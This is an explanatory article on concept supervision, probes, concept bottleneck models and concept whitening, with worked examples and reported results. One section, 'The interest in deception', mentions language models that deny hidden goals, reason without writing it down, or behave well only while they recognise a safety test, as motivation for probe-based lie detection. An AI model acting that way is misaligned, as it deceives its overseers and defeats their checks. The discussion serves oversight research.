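# Whether supervising concepts during training makes them easier to find inside neural networks

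## Concepts, probes and networks trained on concept labels

In concept supervision, people label both the answer to a task and the intermediate properties that people already use to reason about it. Training then ties chosen parts of a neural network to those properties. For instance, a network that grades arthritis from x-rays may learn from the grade that radiologists gave each knee and from their notes on whether the knee has a bone spur. Someone who wants to know why the network gave a certain grade could then, in principle, read the answer from the part that stands for bone spurs. How well this works depends on what "read" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

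A concept here is a property that people can name and label in the data, such as "has a bone spur" or "this statement is true". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, uses the word more broadly for any reusable unit of information, including units that humans have no word for. Concept supervision cannot cover these unnamed units, because nobody can label them.

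The knee example comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which used x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection of images and clinical records from people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The task label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. The concepts are radiologists' ratings of ten features: bone spurs at four places around the joint, hardened bone at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. The original records covered eighteen such features, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, because almost no x-rays showed them, which left the network too few positive examples to learn from.

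### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The lists between input and output are the network's hidden activations. For an x-ray x, a layer with d units produces a vector h of d numbers, one per unit.

Ordinary training doesn't assign a meaning to any unit. A single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, which Barez and colleagues discuss as polysemanticity. A search for "the bone-spur unit" in an ordinary network can therefore fail even when the network detects bone spurs well.

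The information may instead lie along a direction, which is a fixed vector w in the same d-dimensional space as h. The product w·h, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far h lies along w. For example, in a layer with two units and w = (0.6, 0.8), a knee with activations (1, 2) scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and a knee with activations (2, −1) scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If knees with bone spurs score high on w and other knees score low, then w is a direction for bone spurs, even though neither unit is a bone-spur unit. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

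A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. In its usual form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With b = −1, the two knees above get probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.35. To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled x-rays through the finished network, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p comes close to the labels. The network's own weights stay as they were. The simplest probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a paper on detecting lies in language models, has exactly this form, with "deceptive" in the place of "has a bone spur".

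A successful probe shows that information about a concept can be decoded from a network, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to the procedure, because the probe is trained separately from the network and without reference to how the network produces its output. An early layer may encode the presence of a bone spur even if no later layer uses that information. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the concept. If older patients have more spurs, a direction that tracks the appearance of older bone will score well.

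A flexible probe can also memorise the labels, in which case its score reflects the probe more than the network. One check that Belinkov describes is to shuffle the labels at random, refit the probe, and subtract its score on this meaningless task from its original score. The risk of memorisation is a large part of why researchers prefer linear probes, which have little capacity to do so. However, when a linear probe fails, the concept may still be present in a form that no single direction captures.

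Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing its activations and observing the output. An ordinary probe is poorly suited to this. Koh and colleagues point out that even if a probe finds a direction in the activations that represents bone spurs well, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change the network's estimate of that concept without changing anything else.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose a probe gives three knees with bone spurs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two knees without spurs scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to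 pair a knee with spurs and a knee without. The knee with spurs scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Scores unrelated to the concept give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no cut-off between "spur" and "no spur". But anyone who acts on the scores needs a cut-off, and a probe with a high AUROC can perform badly at the one they choose. If five of a hundred healthy knees score above every spurred knee and the other ninety-five score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95. Yet a clinic that tolerates only one false alarm per hundred healthy knees would detect no spurs. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, gives the same warning about probes for deception.

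### Concept bottleneck models

A probe is used to find concepts after a network has been trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is trained to predict them. Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The concept encoder g turns the x-ray x into ten numbers, one for each clinical concept, and the label predictor f turns those numbers into a severity grade. The layer of concepts is called a bottleneck because the x-ray can influence the grade only through these ten numbers. An engineer can turn almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to ten units and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its own concept label. The radiologists' labels are needed only during training, since the network predicts the concepts itself afterwards.

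Training uses two losses, or measures of error. The task loss compares the predicted grade f(g(x)) with the true grade y, for example by squaring the difference. The concept loss compares each concept unit with the radiologists' label for that concept and adds up the ten errors. Koh and colleagues describe three ways to use these losses.

*Independent* training fits the two halves separately. The encoder g learns to predict the concept labels from x-rays, and the label predictor f learns to predict grades from the radiologists' true concept labels. The label predictor first receives the encoder's imperfect predictions when the finished model is used.

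*Sequential* training first fits the encoder g in the same way, then fits the label predictor f on the encoder's predictions. If g predicts hardened bone unreliably, f can learn to give the unit for that concept less weight.

*Joint* training fits both halves at once and minimises a weighted sum:

task loss + λ × concept loss

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the concept errors count in the total loss. If the true grade for one knee is 2 and the model predicts 1.5, the task loss is 0.25. Suppose the ten concept errors add up to 0.4. With λ = 1 the total is 0.65, and perfect concept predictions would remove more than half of it. With λ = 0.01 the total is 0.254, and perfect concept predictions would remove less than 2% of it, so the labels have little effect on training. The model becomes an ordinary network with a ten-unit layer as λ shrinks to zero, and it approaches the sequential model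 as λ grows without limit. At any value in between, the grade error also affects the encoder, and training may move the bone-spur unit away from its label when doing so improves the grade prediction.

For a concept that is either present or absent, a concept unit usually holds a soft score, which is either a probability or the logit (the raw number from which the probability is computed). Converting that score to 0 or 1 gives a hard score, which can carry less information about anything besides the concept.

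The bottleneck makes interventions possible. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the film for a bone spur, she can set the bone-spur unit to "absent" and have f recompute the grade. This doesn't work in a network that predicts the concepts in one branch and the grade in another, because editing the concept branch doesn't change the grade.

Some designs fall between the two. A concept set is incomplete if it leaves out something the grade depends on, and a strict bottleneck may then predict the grade poorly. Engineers can add a side channel, a path from the x-ray to the grade that bypasses the concept units. Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may carry its own information about bone spurs, so editing the bone-spur unit would no longer change everything the model encodes about them.

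### Five questions about one concept unit

Supporters of concept supervision often say that it makes a network more interpretable or legible. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) observes that the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability and uses proxies instead, such as how accurate the concept predictions are and whether correcting them improves the final answer. For a single concept, the claim divides into five questions, each with its own test.

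1. Can an observer read the concept out? Compare the unit's value, or a probe's, with the concept label on new data.
2. Does the concept have its own direction? If so, activations can move along it without also moving along the directions of other concepts. Concept whitening is a layer designed to bring this about.
3. Does the unit carry anything else? Check whether its exact value gives away facts about the task or about other concepts that the true label would not. Researchers call such surplus information leakage.
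4. Does the unit respond to the right evidence? Alter the part of the input where the concept is visible, then alter other parts, and see which change moves the unit.
5. Does the output depend on the unit? Set the unit to another value and see whether the output changes.

An invented network shows how far the answers can come apart. A hospital trains it on labels for two concepts, bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. The grade also depends on hardened bone, which nobody has labelled, so the engineers add a side channel. By local habit, technicians stick a small letter on the film of every knee with a spur and on no others. After training, the network computes the following:

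- spur unit = 1 if the letter is on the film, otherwise 0, plus 0.1 if the bone is hardened
- narrowing unit = 1 if the gap in the joint is narrow, otherwise 0
- side channel = 1 if the bone is hardened, otherwise 0
- grade = 2 × narrowing unit + side channel

| Knee | Spur (and letter) | Narrow joint | Hardened bone | Spur unit | Narrowing unit | Side channel | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
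| A | no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | no | yes | yes | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bone spurs are easy to read out of this network. A cut-off of 0.5 on the spur unit classifies all four knees correctly, and the AUROC is 1. Spurs also have their own direction, since the spur and narrowing units are separate axes and the two conditions occur independently. But the first decimal of the spur unit also reveals whether the bone is hardened. When the letter on knee B is covered, the unit drops to 0 even though the spur is still visible, so the unit would fail entirely on films from another hospital that lack the letters. Setting the unit to 0 by hand on knee B leaves the grade at 2, because the formula for the grade doesn't include the spur unit.

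The narrowing unit is in the same layer, had the same kind of supervision, and passes every test. Small changes to the example would change individual test results for the spur unit. If the grade formula gave the unit some weight, the output would depend on it, but the unit would still respond to the letter. If every knee with a spur also had a narrow joint, one direction could represent both concepts, and each would still be perfectly readable. Removing the side channel would not by itself make the grade depend on spurs, because a label predictor can give any one concept unit a weight of zero.

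### The interest in deception

Some of the interest in these questions comes from people who want to know when a language model is lying, which its text alone may not reveal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set up a case in which two models both deny having a particular hidden goal, but one of them has it. Because the denials match, the lie can only be distinguished from the honest answer by looking inside the models. Written reasoning is an uncertain guide too, since a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes. Barez and colleagues add that a model may recognise a safety test and behave well while it lasts. Linear probes are an obvious method to try because they need little compute and leave the model unchanged. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists these among other advantages, then discusses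 how probes fail.

The same five questions apply when the concept is "this statement is a lie" instead of "has a bone spur". A probe or concept unit could separate lies from honest answers on every test example by detecting an instruction to lie somewhere in the prompt, much as the spur unit responds to a letter on the film. Which of the five questions matter depends on how the probe or unit will be used. An alarm for lies can work even if the signal it reads has no effect on the model's output, but making a model honest by adjusting an internal unit requires the output to depend on that unit.

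Labels for knowing falsehoods are also harder to obtain than labels for bone spurs. A radiologist can label a bone spur by looking at the x-ray, and the label is the same for every network. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model making it believes it is false. They have to infer that belief from evidence in the conversation, from the model's answers once the pressure to lie is gone, or from what its training required it to learn. The same statement can therefore need opposite labels for different models.

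## Reading a concept out of supervised and unsupervised networks

A concept is readable from a network if a stated decoder accurately recovers its label on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the network or the decoder. The definition includes the decoder because the same activations can give very different scores under different decoders. For a CBM, the decoder can be the value of the concept unit. An ordinary network needs a probe, and the score then depends on the layer probed, the form of the probe and the labelled examples used to fit it. Scores also depend on the test data. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of bird photographs between training and testing, the concept error of their CBMs was about 0.07, roughly double its level on normal photographs.

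### Probes against concept units

Koh and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reading. They trained standard networks on task labels alone, fitted a linear probe for each concept, and compared the probes' predictions with those of the concept units in their CBMs. They did this for the knee x-rays and for CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The task on CUB is to name the species, and the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

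| Measure | Linear probes on the standard network | Concept units of the CBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Knees: root mean square error (lower is better) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knees: correlation with the true ratings | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Birds: share of wrong answers | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Birds: F1 score (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical gap between the predicted and true ratings. Koh and colleagues rescaled each knee rating to have a standard deviation of 1, so guessing the average for every knee would give an RMSE of about 1. The squared RMSE is therefore the share of the variation between knees that a decoder fails to explain. This share is about 46% for the probes and 28% for the concept units.

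In the bird data, most attributes are absent from most birds, so a decoder that always answered "absent" would have a low share of wrong answers without detecting any attributes. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of "present" answers that are correct with the share of attributes actually present that the decoder finds. A decoder that always answered "absent" would have an F1 of 0.

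Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network, which uses no concept labels but trains its internal representation to be diverse and smooth, with the aim of making it interpretable. Linear probes on this network had an RMSE of 0.68 on the knee dataset, the same as on the standard network. Training for interpretability in general therefore did not make the concepts radiologists use easier to find, at least on the knee dataset. The network needed too much memory to run on the bird dataset.

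Koh and colleagues concluded that people who already know which concepts matter should train on them directly instead of hoping to recover them afterwards. This is sound advice if the aim is an accurate readout, but the comparison is much weaker evidence of whether concept supervision changes how a network organises information.

### Better features or a stronger decoder

In the knee CBM, the last step from image features to concepts is a single linear layer, which has the same form as a linear probe. But training on the concept labels also adjusts the twelve convolutional layers beneath it, while a probe is fitted to frozen features from a network trained only to predict the grade. In independent and sequential CBMs, the concept error is the error of an image classifier trained only to recognise bone spurs and nine other concepts. It would be surprising if a linear map on features learned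 for another purpose did as well.

The gap therefore has at least two possible causes. Training on grades alone may discard information about bone spurs, or it may keep the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose two units in the standard network each take the value 0 or 1, and a knee has a spur exactly when the two values differ. A small nonlinear probe could classify all four combinations correctly, but no linear probe can. Koh and colleagues report only linear probes. They tried several layers on the knee data and kept the best, but tried only one layer on the bird data.

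The standard bird network probably had most of the concept information. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, and Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model can then get every concept right by identifying the species and looking up its attributes. The standard network named the wrong species in 17.5% of test photographs. A decoder that looked up the predicted species' attributes in a table would make no concept errors on the other 82.5%. If the species that the network confuses differ in a quarter of their attributes, which seems high for birds that look alike, the decoder's overall concept error would be 0.175 × 0.25, or about 0.04. That is less than half the error of the linear probes and close to the error of the CBMs.

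A fairer test would compare two copies of the same network trained on the same images, one with concept labels and one without. A researcher would freeze both copies, fit the same kind of probe to the same layer of each using the same labelled examples, and compare the probes' scores on held-out data. Any difference would then come from the features, not the type of probe. A third copy with random weights would be a useful baseline, because probes can detect some concepts even in an untrained network.

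The test should also include concepts that neither network had labels for. With the knee data, the researcher could train the supervised network on nine of the ten features and probe both networks for the tenth. A good score on a supervised concept shows that the training worked. If the supervised network also scored better than the unsupervised one on the tenth feature, that would be evidence that concept supervision makes a network easier to read in general.

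No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this whole test on a concept bottleneck model (CBM), or to have compared a CBM with probes on a large pretrained model using the same human labels. A few studies have run parts of the test, mostly on networks without a bottleneck.

### Concept labels as an auxiliary loss

In a multitask network, concept labels are used only in an auxiliary loss. Minimizing this loss makes the concepts easier to predict from one of the network's layers, but the task output doesn't have to pass through concept units. The architecture can stay the same with and without the concept labels, so multitask networks are well suited to a matched comparison.

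Koh and colleagues trained multitask networks as a baseline. These networks misidentified 16.2% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and 19.9% for the joint CBM. On the knees, their RMSE for the grade was 0.425, between the standard network's 0.441 and the joint CBM's 0.418. Koh and colleagues didn't report how accurately anyone could read concepts from the multitask networks, which they set aside because the design doesn't support interventions.

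Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) provide some of the missing numbers in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. They mainly studied how to edit the concepts of already trained networks, but they also measured how well each network predicted concepts. They trained an ordinary network on the task alone and fitted a linear probe to it. They then trained the same network further on the task and concept losses together to make a multitask version. They also trained joint CBMs from scratch. The table gives the AUROC for predicting concepts, averaged over the concepts and over ten runs.

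| Data | Ordinary network | Multitask network | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 30 concepts | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| Animal photographs, 85 concepts | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Chest x-rays, 13 concepts | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| Small everyday images, 143 concepts | 0.713 | 0.729 | not trained |

The CBM had an advantage in these comparisons because it learned from concept labels on the full training set, while the probes and the multitask training used only a smaller validation set. It had concept labels for three times as many synthetic examples and animal photographs, and for eight times as many chest x-rays. Even so, its AUROC on the chest x-rays was only 0.001 higher than the ordinary network's, well within the variation between runs.

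The ordinary and multitask networks are better matched, because both used the same concept labels. The main difference is that the labels could change the multitask network's weights but were used only to fit a probe to the ordinary network. The multitask network also got some extra training on the task. Letting the labels change the weights helped clearly on the synthetic data, raising AUROC by 0.068, but hardly at all on the two sets of photographs and x-rays with human-derived labels.

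There was little room to improve on the animal dataset. As in CUB, every member of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species already has most of the information needed to predict them. The chest x-rays are a more informative test because their labels come from the radiologist's report on each patient. The task was to detect whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were mostly specific findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. Representing many of these findings helps a network do the task even without concept labels, which may explain why probes did about as well on the network trained without them.

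Concept supervision appears more helpful on the same x-rays when decoders are compared by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends heavily on how many of the images flagged for a finding really show it. The ordinary network scored 0.170, the multitask network 0.187 and the CBM 0.224, and these differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. A clinic following up the flagged x-rays would notice the difference, although it barely shows in the AUROC. It is unclear how much of the CBM's lead comes from its design and how much from its extra labels.

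The everyday images in the last row come closest to a test on a large pretrained model. Laguna and colleagues built those networks on Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, and left out the CBM because retraining the generator would have taken too much compute. The small gain from multitask training is larger than the variation between runs. However, a language model proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplied the labels, so a probe's score measures agreement with CLIP rather than with human labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that labels from such vision-language models are not yet an accurate substitute for expert annotation, and that CBMs trained on them predict the experts' concepts less accurately.

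### Concepts that training left out

Laguna and colleagues scored only concepts that the supervised networks had labels for. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) comes closest to the full test. It uses the same kind of probe on both networks and reports scores for unlabelled concepts, but in a small setting, the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes.

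Zahorodnii trained recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one moment to the next, to predict what the bird would sense next. The input was a set of 180 distances to the nearest obstacles, compressed to eight numbers. Some networks learned from this prediction task alone. For others, Zahorodnii added a linear probe to the training loss:

prediction loss + λ × probe error

The probe predicted the bird's height, vertical speed and angle from the hidden state, and its errors were used to adjust both its own weights and the network's. The main comparison was between unsupervised networks (λ = 0) and supervised networks (λ = 64).

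As expected, the bird's height, speed and angle were easier to decode from the networks with λ = 64. The probe loss left out other features of the game, and linear probes decoded these better from trained networks than from an untrained one only when λ was 64. With λ = 0, training gave no advantage.

This is evidence that supervising a few concepts can make others more readable, but it has several possible explanations. Zahorodnii's supervised networks were also better at the prediction task, by about as much as doubling their size would have achieved, so their other features may have improved because they modelled the game better overall. The unsupervised networks were also a weak baseline. Among those with 256 hidden units, only 10% got through 500 rounds of training without breaking down, compared with 62.5% of the supervised ones. The labelled and unlabelled features may have overlapped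 too. The training games came from a skilled automated player that steered the bird towards the gaps, so the bird's height was probably correlated with the position of the next gap. The decoding results also show only four networks for each setting.

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), researchers trained image networks to classify one feature, such as an object's shape, while another feature, such as its texture, varied independently of the label. Compared with probes on an untrained network, probes for the target feature generally did better. Probes for the other feature did worse, though still better than chance, because training on labels had partly suppressed features the labels didn't require.

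The two results are compatible. A network needs to track both the bird and the pipes to predict what the bird will sense next, so better features for one may help with the other. A network that only has to name the shape gains nothing from keeping the texture. On this reading, concept supervision should help with an unlabelled concept when that concept is useful for the rest of the training or correlates with a labelled one, and may hurt otherwise. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes*, found something similar when they tested whether networks could learn new attributes from a few examples. Supervised training on one set of attributes transferred poorly to others, and networks did better when they learned first from images without labels and then from the labelled attributes.

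*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence of a drawback. The researchers generated pictures of cartoon robots so that they would know every concept exactly. The task was to tell two types of robot apart, partly by whether their feet were pointy or flat. Feet came in ten varieties, but the training robots had only six, and the concept labels named each of the six without saying which were pointy. This mimics a common situation, where annotators list what they see in a sample and miss the more general property.

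One of Skirzyński and colleagues' models, an energy-based CBM, uses a single encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the type of robot. When they retrained it without the concept losses, its accuracy at predicting the type rose in all four runs, by about 8 percentage points on average. Learning an incomplete set of concepts had made the encoding less informative about the robot's type. They didn't probe the two encodings for foot shape, so the experiment doesn't show which concepts became harder to read.

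Skirzyński and colleagues probed a concept embedding model, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept with a short vector instead of a single number. They tested whether a linear probe could identify pointy feet from the foot vectors of robots whose foot variety had never appeared in training. When they fitted the probe to other robots with these new varieties, it was right at least 99% of the time. When they fitted the same kind of probe to the training robots, its accuracy on the new varieties ranged from 30% to 90% across four runs. So the vectors encoded the difference between pointy and flat feet, but the direction that separated them couldn't be found reliably from the familiar varieties alone. They didn't run the same probes on their ordinary network, so it is unknown whether concept supervision made that direction easier or harder to find.

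## Concept whitening and separate directions for concepts

A linear probe can accurately detect beds from a layer's activations even when beds and airplanes produce nearly the same activations, because it needs only a small, consistent difference. Separation is a stricter property that requires examples of the two concepts to point in nearly perpendicular directions and each concept to have its own axis, so that one coordinate rises for beds and another for airplanes. Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

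Concept whitening is a layer designed to give each concept its own axis. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduced it as a replacement for batch normalisation, a standard layer that shifts and rescales each unit separately. Whitening also removes the correlations between units. The method has since spread beyond photographs. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025), for example, applies it to a network that classifies crystals.

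### Centring, whitening and rotation

Suppose a layer has two units, and four images produce the raw activations below. The other columns show what each step of concept whitening does to them.

| Image | Raw | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | (13, 11) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Airplane | (11, 13) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Street | (7, 9) | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
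| Beach | (9, 7) | (−1, −3) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The raw vectors for the bed and the airplane have a cosine similarity of 0.99, mostly because all four images lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. Centring subtracts the mean activation μ, which is (10, 10) here, and lowers the similarity to 0.6. The similarity is still well above zero because the two units tend to rise and fall together, which stretches the data along a diagonal.

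Whitening removes the stretch. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. A whitening matrix W is any matrix for which WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and the whitened activations are

ψ(z) = W(z − μ)

In the example, Σ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), and one suitable W has rows (1/4, 1/4) and (−1/2, 1/2). After whitening, each unit has a variance of 1 and the two units are uncorrelated. The bed and airplane vectors are now orthogonal, but neither lies on an axis. The first unit is 1 for both images, so its value can't be used to tell them apart.

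Many matrices satisfy the condition on W, because whitened data stay whitened under any rotation. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to assign concepts to axes. They look for a matrix Q whose columns q₁, q₂ and so on are the new axes, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. For each labelled concept j, they average qⱼ·ψ(z) over example images of that concept. They choose Q to make the sum of these averages as large as possible:

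maximise Σⱼ average of qⱼ·ψ(z) over examples of concept j, subject to QᵀQ = I

In this formula, Σ means a sum and I is the identity matrix. In the example, the bed has a value of 1 on the first original axis and the airplane has a value of 1 on the second, for a total of 2. Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the total to 2.83, the maximum. The first coordinate is then nonzero only for the bed, and the second only for the airplane.

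Unlabelled axes don't appear in this sum. In a layer with 512 units and seven labelled concepts, the other 505 axes are uncorrelated with the concept axes and with each other, but have no assigned meaning.

### Training with concept examples

The concept examples can come from a different dataset than the one used for the main task. Chen and colleagues trained networks to name scenes in Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. The concepts came from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined 80 kinds of everyday object. The researchers cropped out each object and used the crops of beds, for instance, as examples of "bed".

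Training alternates between two kinds of update. On most steps, the network sees a batch of scenes, and the scene-naming error adjusts the weights before and after the whitening layer. The layer also updates its running estimates of μ and W from these scenes, while Q stays fixed. After every 20 steps, the network sees a batch of crops for each concept, and these update only Q. An ordinary gradient step would leave the axes no longer at right angles, so the researchers use a formula called the Cayley transform:

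Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Here G is the gradient of the alignment loss (the negative of the sum above) and η is the step size. The matrix that multiplies Q is always a rotation, so the new axes stay orthogonal. Q needs repeated updates because the scene batches keep changing the activations it rotates.

An engineer can add a whitening layer to a trained network and then train the network for one more pass through the data. Chen and colleagues did this with four common image networks and three concepts at a time. Accuracy at naming the scene changed by less than one percentage point in every case. The largest drop was from 54.5% to 53.9%, in the 18-layer ResNet18. Two of the larger networks improved slightly.

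### How well concept labels alone separate concepts

The paper's most informative experiment compares three versions of ResNet18 on seven COCO concepts. The standard version had an ordinary batch normalisation layer, the second added an auxiliary loss that trained the layer's first few units to classify the concepts, and the third had a whitening layer instead. Chen and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts and between images of the same concept, then divided the first by the second. A low ratio means that images of a concept resemble one another much more than they resemble images of other concepts. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the average similarity by the average ratio.

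| Network | Between-concept similarity | Ratio to within-concept similarity | Implied within-concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| With auxiliary concept loss | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| With concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The middle row is the most relevant to concept supervision. Training on concept labels barely separated the concepts. The ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, and the raw similarity between concepts stayed at about 0.74. Chen and colleagues conclude that a layer can distinguish concepts well without representing them in orthogonal directions.

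The auxiliary loss helps explain this. It is a cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the differences between the concept scores. Adding the same amount to all seven scores doesn't change it, so the loss doesn't push the network to remove a large component that every image shares. The loss also acts directly on only the first few units, whereas the similarities are computed over the whole layer. Suppose the labelled units are (5, 0) for a bed and (0, 5) for an airplane, and the remaining units hold the same pattern, of length 10, for both. The labelled units are orthogonal, but the cosine similarity of the full vectors is 100/125, or 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that concept labels didn't reorganise the layer as a whole. It doesn't show that the labelled units overlapped, so it can't settle how well the concept units of a CBM are separated.

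Between-concept similarity fell to 0.05 after whitening, but this is weak evidence on its own that whitening separated the concepts. Within-concept similarity fell too, to around 0.14, so even two pictures of beds were close to orthogonal. This is normal in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions, for example, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to studies that found orthogonal concepts in language models after a whitening step. In its experiments, random, untrained vectors showed the same geometry once whitened. The ratio of within-concept to between-concept similarity is better evidence. If whitening had scattered the images at random, different images of the same concept would have been no more alike than images of different concepts, but they were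 nearly three times as alike.

How separate concepts are without supervision also depends on the model and the layer. *Capsule Lens* (2026) measured this at different depths in ordinary pretrained models, using its own score for separation. In several image encoders, the score rose sharply towards the last layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, it generally fell in later layers, most clearly for concepts about individual words. An experiment on one late layer of an image network is therefore a poor guide to how separate concepts would be in a language model without supervision.

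### Single axes as concept detectors

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an image's position on one axis was enough to detect a concept. They trained whitening layers on 14 COCO concepts, seven at a time, and computed the AUROC for each axis, using crops of the other 79 kinds of object as negatives. They compared these scores with those of the best single filter (a unit in an image network) for each concept in a standard network, and with those of concept vectors (the directions that linear probes find). The whitened axes generally had the highest AUROC across eight layers.

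The axes identified their concepts much better with whitening at layer 16 than at layer 2. The AUROC was 0.993 for airplanes, 0.966 for people and 0.906 for beds at layer 16, compared with 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692 at layer 2. The images highest on the airplane axis at layer 2 mostly showed a white or grey object against a blue background. An early layer contains colours and textures but little about whole objects, and a rotation can only align an axis with information the layer already contains.

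The comparison with concept vectors wasn't quite even. Their probes were trained to distinguish crops of the concept from random whole scenes in the main dataset, but the negatives in the test were crops of other objects. A vector that captured the difference between close-ups and wide views would have worked in training and failed in the test. The whitening layer had to place seven kinds of crop on seven different axes, which is closer to what the test measured. In a smaller study of skin lesions by the same researchers, whitening gave a higher AUROC than the other methods for whether the patient was under 20, but about the same for whether the lesion was at least 10 mm across.

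### What a change of axes can't do

Whitening followed by rotation is a linear map, z′ = A(z − μ), where A = QᵀW. It is also invertible, provided no unit is an exact linear combination of the others, so the original activations can be recovered from the new ones. This limits what the map can achieve. Take any linear probe w·z + b on the original activations, and define

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b + w·μ

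Then w′·z′ + b′ = w·z + b for every image. Each probe on either layer therefore has an exact counterpart on the other, so the best possible linear probe has the same accuracy on both.

For the four images, position on the bed axis after all three steps equals (3z₁ − z₂ − 20)/5.66, where z₁ and z₂ are the raw activations. This gives (39 − 11 − 20)/5.66, or 1.41, for the bed and 0 for the airplane. A probe on the untouched network could use the same formula, but whitening changes the relation between reading a concept and moving towards it. In the centred activations, the bed lies in the direction (3, 1), while the formula's weights point along (3, −1). Pushing the activations along those weights to strengthen "bed" would also lower the airplane reading. After whitening and rotation, a push along the bed axis strengthens "bed" without changing the airplane reading.

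The equivalence has two practical exceptions. The first is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers usually apply when fitting probes. A concept that changes the activations only slightly needs large weights to read, which the penalty discourages. Whitening rescales that small variation to a standard size, so a regularised probe may find the concept more easily, especially from few labelled examples. The second exception arises in image networks, where each filter produces a grid of values, one per position in the image. The equivalence holds at each position, but to get a single score per image, Chen and colleagues average the highest values from each small region of the grid. Taking a maximum isn't linear, so doing it after a rotation can give scores that no linear probe could compute from the unrotated scores.

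Apart from these cases, any improvement must come either from retraining, which can change the features themselves, or from convenience, since a user can read one axis without fitting a probe. Chen and colleagues retrained their whitened networks for a full pass through the data, so their results mix the two. A useful control would be to whiten and rotate a frozen network's activations, then undo the map before the next layer. The network's output would stay the same, and any gap between this network and the retrained one would come from retraining.

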